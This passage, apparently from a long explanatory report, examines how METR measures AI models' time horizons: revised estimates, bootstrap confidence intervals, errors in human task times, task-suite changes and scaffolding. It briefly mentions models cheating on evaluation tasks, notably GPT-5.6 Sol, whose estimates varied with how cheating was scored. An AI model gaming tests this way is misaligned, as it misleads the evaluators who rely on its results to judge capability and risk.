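On February 20, METR added GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. It first gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. Less than two weeks later, it corrected the regularization mistake and recalculated both horizons from the same attempts. The 50% horizon fell to 12 hours and the 80% horizon rose slightly. Articles from February may therefore quote a figure for Opus 4.6 that METR no longer uses.

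METR added GPT-5.4 to the chart on April 10 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on April 15. On May 8, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The finished model's time horizon may differ, because METR tested a version that preceded it.

The words "at least" reflect the 16-hour limit on reliable measurements with TH1.1, which METR announced on the same day. They don't mean that METR was 95% confident that the horizon exceeded 16 hours, since the interval extends well below that.

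More than a year earlier, a participant in a LessWrong discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* had predicted this problem. They calculated that if horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, they would reach 16 hours in another 12 months, and METR would then be unable to measure them with HCAST. METR announced its limit almost 13 months after the o3 result. The forecast was impressively close, although it concerned the old task suite, which METR had lengthened in the meantime.

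### What METR publishes and what is missing

METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. METR tells readers not to treat its time horizon chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It tries to cover notable releases, and it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

How soon METR publishes an estimate depends a good deal on whether it had the model before release. It added o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its chart at about the time they were released. It did not add Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, or GPT-5.2, released in December, until February. It added Claude Opus 4.6 only about two weeks after release.

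Some of the delay is practical, because METR has to learn how each new model behaves and choose a scaffold for it. For a model that is free to download, METR must also find a company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, so that the private tasks don't leak.

The order in which METR adds models to the chart therefore partly reflects its workload. When METR adds a record-holder, that model may have been public for weeks, and a stronger one may already have replaced it. METR bases its trend on the models' release dates, and using the dates when it published the estimates would give a different rate of improvement.

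METR gave no individual reasons why Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were missing from the chart in mid-2026. It may not have tested them, or it may have tested them and not trusted the results. The second possibility would matter more, because if METR has the most trouble measuring models that are too strong for its tasks or that cheat often, the chart will tend to omit them and its highest figure will lag behind the real frontier.

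The estimates for older models also have gaps. When METR introduced TH1.1, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR also left out models that were far behind the best ones at release, since they were unlikely to affect the trend. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not among the 14, even though Grok 4 had briefly held the highest estimate.

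Coverage before release is even narrower. Every model in the table with a published pre-deployment report came from OpenAI, with the possible exception of the early Claude Mythos Preview, for which the chart gives only a figure. This reflects which companies gave METR access, and on what terms, more than which models most needed testing. It also limits how far the horizons can support the aim, stated in METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), of assessing the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry.

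### GPT-5.6 Sol and the new suite

METR had more ways to examine GPT-5.6 Sol than it had described for o3. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safety restrictions. It also provided updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold.

Even with the greater access, METR's time horizon estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and it did not regard any of them as robust. METR judged that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The time horizon had been the main measurement in the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier.

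In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results for public models on TH2, with horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested models that autumn on other kinds of work, which this figure does not cover. Newsroom America describes an exercise in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

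The new figure is more trustworthy than a 27-hour estimate on TH1.1 would have been, because TH2 has much longer tasks and 27 hours is not at the very edge of what it can measure. But the rise from 16 hours in May to 27 in November is a poor measure of how much models improved in those six months, because the May figure was a minimum on a different suite and its interval already included 27 hours.

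## What the confidence intervals cover and what they leave out

METR's 95% confidence interval mainly covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks. A different set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different horizon, and the interval estimates how different. It leaves out errors that affect the whole suite at once, such as those that would arise if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow as a group.

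### Redrawing the tasks

METR can't build a second suite to find out how much its choice of tasks mattered. Instead it simulates new suites by drawing at random from the tasks it already has, a technique called the bootstrap. METR's version is hierarchical because it draws at three levels. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families, and for a model tested on it, one round goes like this:

1. The software draws 79 families at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families come up two or three times, and on average about 37% don't come up at all.
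2. Within each of these families, it draws as many tasks as the family contains, again with repeats.
3. For each of these tasks, it draws from the model's actual attempts in the same way. A task with four successes in six attempts might come out with three this time, or five.
4. It recalculates the family weights and fits the curve again, which produces a new horizon.

Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds. The 95% interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resulting horizons.

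Drawing whole families matters because some contain as many as 20 similar tasks. If the software drew tasks one at a time, it would treat 20 crossword puzzles as 20 separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow. The curve fit treats every attempt as independent, an assumption Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong". The bootstrap doesn't depend on that assumption because it keeps or drops related results together.

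Most of an interval's width comes from sampling the tasks, and much less from sampling the attempts. GPT-5 got the same result on every attempt at about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so resampling those attempts changes nothing. Running each task sixty times instead of six would barely narrow the interval. According to METR's March note, uncertainty about the tasks is often a factor of two in each direction.

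The interval therefore estimates only how far the horizon would move if METR had drawn another set of tasks from the same population. But METR didn't sample its tasks from a list. In its January note, METR said it mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years, and conceded that the population behind the suite is not well defined. The interval can't account for kinds of software work that METR never turned into tasks.

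The bootstrap also keeps the form of the curve, the scaffold and the scoring rules the same in every round, so it can miss errors such as METR's regularization mistake. Because every round repeated the faulty calculation, the interval shifted along with the estimate and did not reveal the mistake.

### The width in months of progress

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes around an estimate of 162 minutes. It is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, because the estimate is 2.16 times the lower bound and the upper bound is 2.16 times the estimate.

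The top of the interval is 4.7 times the bottom, a span of about 2.2 doublings (log₂ 4.7 ≈ 2.2). That is about 16 months of progress if the horizons of the best models double every seven months, or about 9 months if they double every four. From this interval alone, a reader can't tell whether the model was well behind the best models of its time or well ahead of them.

METR's researchers interpret the intervals similarly. In a January note, one of them wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon, estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

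### Comparing two models

The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended at 1 hour 34 minutes, and the one for GPT-5 began at 1 hour 8 minutes. This overlap does not imply that the two models might have been equally capable, because METR tested both on largely the same tasks.

If two models are tested on the same tasks, and those tasks happen to be easy for the time they take humans, both models' time horizons will be overestimated. But the easiness of the tasks can't explain why one model completed more of them than the other.

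Kwa and colleagues make the same point about AI models. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, and a sample of tasks that are easy for models lengthens every model's horizon. METR found an example when it checked its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Removing seven apparently faulty tasks raised that model's horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised GPT-5's by about the same percentage. Both estimates had been too low, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was still about 1.2 times GPT-5's.

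METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals don't show how closely the errors of two models are related. A paired comparison accounts for this relationship. In each round, the software draws one set of families and tasks, uses it for both models, and records the ratio of the first model's horizon to the second's. It still draws the attempts separately, since each model made its own. The middle 95% of the ratios is the interval for the comparison. If that whole interval lies above 1, the results favour the first model, even if the two models' separate intervals overlap.

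The benefit of pairing depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors in the two horizons. With the horizons on a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the difference between them, *s*, is given by

s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two models. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, which gives 0.45 doublings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table uses a correlation of 0.7 as an illustration. That value fits a remark in METR's January note that the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those for single models.

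| Comparison | Ratio of horizons | 95% range if errors were independent | 95% range if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.4 | 0.96 – 6.2 | 1.5 – 4.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5 | 1.2 | 0.41 – 3.4 | 0.66 – 2.1 |

With pairing, GPT-5 is clearly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is still inconclusive, and at this correlation one horizon would have to be about 1.8 times the other to settle it. METR therefore needed its other evidence to conclude that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a mild improvement. Similarly, according to the January note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

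Shared errors also affect a trend less than they affect a single horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240, although the individual horizons behind it were far less certain.

### Why the intervals widened

Until late 2025, the confidence intervals for the best models ran from about half to about twice the estimate. They then became much wider, mostly at the upper end.

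| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ bottom | Top ÷ estimate | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 28 min – 1 h 34 min | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min – 4 h 41 min | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min – 5 h 50 min | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min – 21 h 8 min | 2.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
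| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5.3 – 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about 25 months of progress if time horizons double every seven months, or 15 months if they double every four. Its shape reflects a shortage of long tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the model fails. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that TH1.1 had 19 tasks that take humans more than 8 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

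That left five long tasks it never solved, and they provide much of the evidence for an upper limit. If each is the only task in its family, the bootstrap would draw them a total of five times per round on average, but no more than twice in about 12% of rounds. In those rounds, with so few failures at the long end, the fitted curve declines slowly and reaches 50% far beyond the longest task.

The top of the interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so it comes from extending the formula into a range where METR had no results. The bottom is better supported because most redrawn suites still contain many tasks several hours long that the model solved. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and she added that the times humans need for the long tasks were more often guesses.

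A narrower interval does not guarantee a better measurement. The interval for the early Claude Mythos Preview was proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, even though the Mythos estimate was at the 16-hour limit beyond which METR considered TH1.1 unreliable.

### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap holds each task's human time fixed, as if METR knew it exactly. But METR typically has only about four human attempts at a task, some of which fail, and for some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.

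In its March note, METR measured how rough these times are by comparing different people's successful times on the same task, and experts' estimates with measured times where both existed. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. Taking the geometric mean of several attempts reduces the error, but a task with an estimated time has only one figure. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of a task the contributor wrote and 10 hours for the hard version.

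Outside analysts have often had to treat the human times as exact too. Moss did so in his reanalysis because he lacked some of the raw data, and he warned that this made his intervals too narrow.

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published an analysis that included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans when estimating time horizons and doubling times. AI wrote nearly all of the code, which is public. This made the confidence intervals 14% wider. If the extra width is split evenly between the two ends on a logarithmic scale, the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would grow from 75–350 minutes to about 67–390 minutes.

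This change is small for such noisy data because METR rates some tasks too long and others too short, so the errors partly cancel out. The original bootstrap also captures some of the noise already, since each time it redraws a task, it redraws that task's mistaken time as well. Kwa and colleagues had similarly found that multiplying every human time by a random factor had little effect on their forecasts.

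Errors in the human times are more serious if they run in the same direction on every task. METR's formula depends only on the ratio between the horizon and the human time, so if all the human times doubled, every horizon would double too. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that would put the horizon anywhere from 70 minutes to 6 hours 13 minutes. This range extends slightly beyond METR's published interval at both ends, and the published interval doesn't account for this kind of error.

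For an error of that size, the average speed of METR's contractors would have to differ from that of the people they are meant to represent by as much as a fairly fast or slow contractor differs from the group's average. That seems unlikely if they are meant to represent skilled professionals in general, but the answer could change for a different group. The January note acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, so using their times would give every model a shorter horizon.

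None of this would change the doubling time much, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the relative growth from one model to the next. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Some errors in the human times have a predictable direction. METR uses only successful attempts, so its times understate how long the hardest tasks can take. The HCAST contributor gives a hypothetical example of two tasks, one taking people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and the other anywhere from 1 to 100. If METR measured a time for both, the times would be about the same, because the people who needed far longer would not be among the successes.

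An analyst can correct for this by treating a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. ErnestScribbler's increase of 28 to 47% would give GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of roughly 3 hours 30 minutes to 4 hours. The full correction may be too large, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

Noise has the opposite effect on the strongest models. If METR's task times contain random errors, the longest ones will tend to be too high, because overrating a task moves it up the list. A model that solves those tasks then appears to have done longer work than it did. At the other end, a three-hour task rated at 20 minutes makes a model look unreliable on short work, which lowers its 80% horizon.

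METR tried to estimate the size of this effect by adding random errors to the human times and observing how the recalculated horizons changed as the errors grew. It then extended that relationship backwards to guess what the horizons would be if the human times had no errors. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

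The backward step is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. For the best models, METR could not rule out any correction between zero and a 60% reduction. A simpler test, which capped human times at 8 hours, reduced the horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%.

For Opus 4.6, the two corrections could largely cancel out. A 36% reduction followed by an increase of 28 to 47% would leave its horizon 6 to 18% below the published 12 hours. For earlier models, only the increase would matter. Correcting both biases might therefore make recent progress look slightly slower, although METR's estimate of the noise effect is too rough to establish this.

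### The bias that could change the trend

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the human times for the longer, harder tasks would be too short relative to those for the easier ones. This error would not cancel out of the doubling time, because it would affect strong models more than weak ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

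Suppose the people who attempted eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted one-minute tasks. A rise in horizon from one minute to eight hours would look like 8.9 doublings, but on a consistent scale it would be 9.9, and the doubling time would be about 10% shorter. If the whole mismatch lay between one-hour and eight-hour tasks, three doublings would become four, and the doubling time over that range would be 25% shorter.

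Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, only experts' estimates, which could introduce a similar distortion. METR credits this concern to its researcher Tom Cunningham in its January note. If the experts consistently overestimated or underestimated how long these tasks take, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

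## How the choice of tasks moves the figure

METR's suites contain few tasks hard enough to separate the best models from one another, so a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon by a quarter or more. METR has measured this effect by excluding faulty tasks, excluding public tasks, and testing the same models on a revised suite.

### What the suites contain

When METR (2026) turned TH1 into TH1.1, it added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors or an easy way to cheat.

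| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

The horizon of a current model depends mainly on the 162 tasks in TH1.1 that don't come from SWAA. Most of these come from HCAST, which covers cybersecurity, machine learning, general software engineering and general reasoning. HCAST has 189 tasks, according to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and TH1.1 already uses most of them. To expand the suite much further, METR had to find or build new tasks.

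METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, to 31, but had measured human times for only five of them. Measuring the rest would be expensive. METR's contractors succeeded a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, so timing three successful attempts at one such task would take almost 15 attempts on average.

Even the count of 31 overstates how well the suite can measure performance on very long tasks. By Cotra's count, only 19 of the 31 take people more than 8 hours, which would mean that METR rates the other 12, including the five from RE-Bench, at exactly 8 hours.

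### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

For most of 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which TH1 had only 14 tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 objected that AI safety researchers, and probably investors, were drawing large conclusions from these 14 results.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much having few tasks of a given length can affect the estimate. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but none of the six that take two to four hours. METR's curve, fitted to both results, put the model's horizon at 59 minutes, even though it solved more than half of the tasks just above that length. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests. Shash42 suspected that Anthropic had been wary of teaching its models hacking skills. If so, the model's horizon was partly a result of company policy.

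A developer could also raise its model's horizon by training it on problems similar to the HCAST tasks. METR has published descriptions of these tasks, and many of those in this range involve cybersecurity or machine learning. The developer might do this to improve its place on the chart or because customers want a model that is good at such problems. Shash42 thought the second reason more likely, and expected the gains to carry over poorly to other work.

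Scores quoted by a commenter on the post allow a rough estimate of how much a single task affects the horizon. GPT-5 scored 70% on the whole suite, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. If these are plain averages over 170 tasks, the difference is eight or nine tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long, so each additional task solved lengthened the horizon by roughly 9%. Another commenter compared the results for Opus 4.5 at different task lengths and judged it one or two months ahead of the trend, while its horizon suggested it was four and a half months ahead. The commenter attributed much of the difference to the curve fit.

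The objection weakens individual estimates more than it weakens the trend. METR fits its curve to every task in the suite, so results on ten-minute and eight-hour tasks also affect the estimate of a two-hour horizon. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A commenter who avoided that assumption by using only tasks near each horizon found a similar trend, with somewhat wider uncertainty intervals. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, tried a different curve and also found exponential growth.

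One of the original paper's authors disagreed with parts of the post but put the number and distribution of tasks near the top of his list of the measure's weaknesses. In the January note that followed, METR said it had kept the suite small because it preferred quality to quantity, but that the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem. METR considered the paper's most important results to be the slope of the long-run trend and the date, about 2030, when it would reach a month of human work. It thought the exact horizon of any particular model mattered less. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it offers less support to a pre-deployment evaluation, which has to judge one particular model.

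The note also partly concedes the point about training. If a program can score a task, a developer can train a model on similar tasks. To avoid overestimating what models can do in practice, METR would need to build tasks more realistic than those developers train on, which the note says is hard.

### Faulty tasks

Models may fail a task because it is broken, and the last unsolved tasks in a benchmark are often the broken ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked for this by reviewing many of an earlier checkpoint's failed attempts. Many of the failures seemed genuine, but in other cases the instructions were ambiguous or the task relied on tools the model didn't have.

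Leaving out the seven tasks METR identified as problematic raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5's to about 2 hours 55 minutes, a 28% increase for each.

The increase from removing the faulty tasks was larger than the 18% gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Comparing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon without those tasks to GPT-5's with them would have shown an improvement of more than 50%, mostly because the tasks had changed.

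The longer estimate isn't necessarily better, because METR looked only at failures. It could find tasks where a model was wrongly marked as failing, but not tasks where one was wrongly marked as passing, so the check could hardly lower the time horizon. METR called the procedure highly biased and kept 2 hours 42 minutes as its main estimate. It judged that removing other faulty tasks would not change its view of the risk.

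### The composite agent

To find out how long a horizon TH1 could measure, METR also calculated the horizon of an imaginary composite agent, given the best result any real agent achieved on each task. This horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks.

Every result in the composite came from a real agent, so those tasks were evidently solvable. METR therefore treated the composite's horizon as a rough lower bound on the longest horizon the suite could legitimately measure. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was far below the composite's, which supported METR's view that the suite was not yet saturated.

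But choosing the best agent after seeing the results also rewards luck. Suppose ten agents each have an even chance of solving a task, and each tries it six times. The chance that at least one succeeds five or six times is about 69%. The composite would then get a success rate of at least 83% on a task that each agent solves only half the time on average. Some of its successes may also have come from cheating. METR doubted that anyone could build an agent nearly this good if it had only one attempt at each task.

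The composite was also more sensitive to the faulty tasks than the real models were. Removing those tasks lengthened its horizon by more than half, compared with 28% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An agent that solves nearly everything has few failures left to limit its horizon, so each remaining failure has a larger effect. Real models reached this range within four months, when METR reported a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had measured that on TH1.1.

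### The effect of the public tasks on Opus 4.6

The problem statements and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are public, with a request that developers not train on them. In its March note, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, whose five problems are all public. The table lists the four problems on which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, did not succeed in every attempt.

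| RE-Bench problem | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with shuffled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

This pattern would also appear if Opus 4.6 had seen the solutions in training. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores were probably legitimate, because RE-Bench rewards repeated optimization of a measurable result and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on such problems in other tests.

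If METR is right, the 7-hour estimate is no more correct than the 12-hour one. Both describe the same model, but on different mixes of tasks, and METR never had a precise rule for what share of the suite should be optimization problems.

### The same models on TH1 and TH1.1

METR tested several models on both suites. The estimates below come from its January 2026 comparison, before it corrected the regularization mistake.

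| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | +18% |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |

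Nearly all the new estimates fall within the old 95% confidence intervals. The exception in this table is the later GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old interval's lower end of 4 minutes.

The changes affected some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on TH1 but 1.5 times on TH1.1. A comparison of two models on the same tasks is more reliable than either model's estimate alone, but it can still change if the tasks change.

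On TH1.1, horizons fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones, so progress looks faster. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in their distribution of difficulty, as naturally happens when tasks are added to a suite without strict selection criteria. It considered TH1.1 the better suite and accepted a slight change in what the horizon measures.

The suites overlap less than their totals suggest. The unchanged SWAA count implies that METR didn't change the SWAA tasks. If so, 89 of the 162 longer tasks in TH1.1 come from the old suite, and METR revised 53 of those, leaving only 36 exactly the same as before.

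When METR changed its task suite, it also replaced the software that runs the tasks, switching from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran three models on the new tasks with both programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes with Vivaria and 57 minutes with Inspect, while o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 minutes with Inspect. The new software therefore explains little of the difference between the old and new suites' estimates.

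### Why o3 has several horizons

METR's April 2025 chart shows a horizon of 92 minutes for o3, while the paper that introduced the method lists about 110 minutes. The paper first appeared four weeks before o3's release, so its figure must come from a later revision and a separate calculation.

Differences of this size are common in METR's recalculations. With the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect. With the new tasks, METR published estimates of 116 to 121 minutes, depending on the software and the set of runs. All these estimates, including the 92 and the 110, lie within o3's original interval of 48 to 165 minutes.

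### Why TH1.1 stops being reliable at 16 hours

The time-horizon formula helps explain the 16-hour limit that METR announced in May 2026. As an example, two hypothetical models could have horizons of 16 and 32 hours and the same shallow slope that METR's results imply for Opus 4.6, about 0.41 per doubling.

| Task length | Predicted success, 16-hour horizon | Predicted success, 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
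| 8 hours | 60% | 69% |
| 30 hours | 41% | 51% |

Although one horizon is twice the other, the predicted success rates differ by only 9 or 10 percentage points, even on the longest tasks in the suite. That is about three of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model tends to solve a task on every attempt or on none, its success rate over 31 such tasks has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance differences in which tasks METR chose could easily produce a gap that large.

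To solve this problem, METR needs tasks that a model with a 16-hour horizon would usually fail, not more attempts. On this curve, such a model would still solve about two-fifths of the hardest tasks in TH1.1.

The same difficulty appeared when METR capped human times at eight hours. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which METR took as evidence that grossly overestimated task lengths did not cause the long horizons. But those horizons were also extrapolations from the formula, because no task in the altered data was longer than eight hours.

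### Longer tasks in TH2

Kinniment and colleagues rate the tasks in TH2 using both difficulty estimates and baselines (METR's term for timed attempts by people). Estimates are hard to avoid for the longest tasks because few contractors would finish one that takes a week or more.

Timing people on tasks also becomes less useful as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues found that by November, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. METR therefore has fewer tasks that its contractors can finish but the best models cannot.

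Very long tasks are also harder to define. METR's January note points out that every task in its suite is self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might complete the whole project alone. The suite had no tasks in which a model exchanges messages with a person, so its results could not distinguish between these two abilities.

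To compare results from two suites, METR needs models it has tested on both. When it introduced TH1.1, it combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. A mismatch between suites makes little difference to a doubling time measured over such a long period.

The choice of tasks can make a large difference to comparisons over a few months. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between TH1 and TH1.1 without any change to the model. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November, the best models would need a little over two months to improve that much. A similar shift between TH1.1 and TH2 would look like progress if one model had been tested only on TH1.1 and the other only on TH2.

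Nguyen and Fithian advised readers to look at horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite gains longer tasks. This advice is particularly relevant to TH2. If difficulty levels off among its longest tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes on TH1.1, a small improvement could add days to a model's horizon. The report by Kinniment and colleagues includes a section on robustness checks and an appendix of time horizon diagnostics.

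### Horizons on other kinds of work

METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 2 hours 2 minutes on TH1, but in its January note METR put the model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

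The choice of tasks can also change the measured rate of growth. When METR applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with estimated human completion times, the time horizon doubled in under three months, compared with about seven months on METR's own suite at the time.

For some collections of tasks, a horizon may not be meaningful. The method requires success to become less likely as tasks get longer. OpenAI built SWE-Lancer from paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours of work involved, but found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. The January note's author still did not know why.

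Even for similar work, the choice of human comparison can change the result. *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that a single curve fits models released from June 2023 to February 2026 well. Its human times are a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help. METR timed real people and let those working on RE-Bench use language models. AI help shortens the human times and therefore the horizons, so the same model could have a longer horizon on WeirdML for this reason alone.

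The largest reported gap is between horizons on benchmarks and horizons on work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models on September 1, 2026, his estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

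The 26.7-hour figure is an estimate converted from ECI, an index that combines many benchmark scores, and not a METR measurement. METR's November result of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, and its 80% horizons have generally been four to ten times shorter than its 50% horizons. That would suggest an 80% horizon of about 3 to 7 hours, or roughly 13 to 34 times OpenAI's figure. The gap is still large, but the conversion accounts for most of the difference between a ratio of 133 and one of 30.

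Naam attributes part of the gap to the choice of tasks, because benchmark builders favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score, while real work is messier. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. This could greatly affect the 80% horizon, since no model could have one if more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible.

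## Scaffolds, token budgets and the version of the model tested

A model's measured time horizon can depend on the scaffold and token budget METR gives it, as well as on the tasks. A poor scaffold, a small budget or an unfinished checkpoint would usually lead METR to underestimate the horizon. In METR's tests up to early 2026, neither the developers' own scaffolds nor larger budgets lengthened the measured horizon much. Research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that budgets matter more for newer models and longer tasks.

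### Preparing a model

METR calls its preparation "elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If the model is unreleased, METR first has to control who can use it and debug unfamiliar features of the developer's interface. METR then uses a small practice set, before running the main suite, to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, which are caused by the setup rather than a lack of ability.

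METR adjusts a scaffold on different tasks from those it uses to score the model, since using the same tasks for both would make the estimated horizon too long. In a short evaluation, the greater risk is that METR counts a fixable fault against the model. When METR tested OpenAI's early o1 models, small changes to the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many failures still looked fixable when its access ended, so it could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities. METR's brief tests of o3 with simple scaffolds probably also made that model's first horizon estimate too short, by an unknown amount.

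A short access period can also lead METR to do less testing of its own. It had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before publishing its results in September 2026, and ran only a few evaluations. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew about earlier models.

### What the scaffolds do

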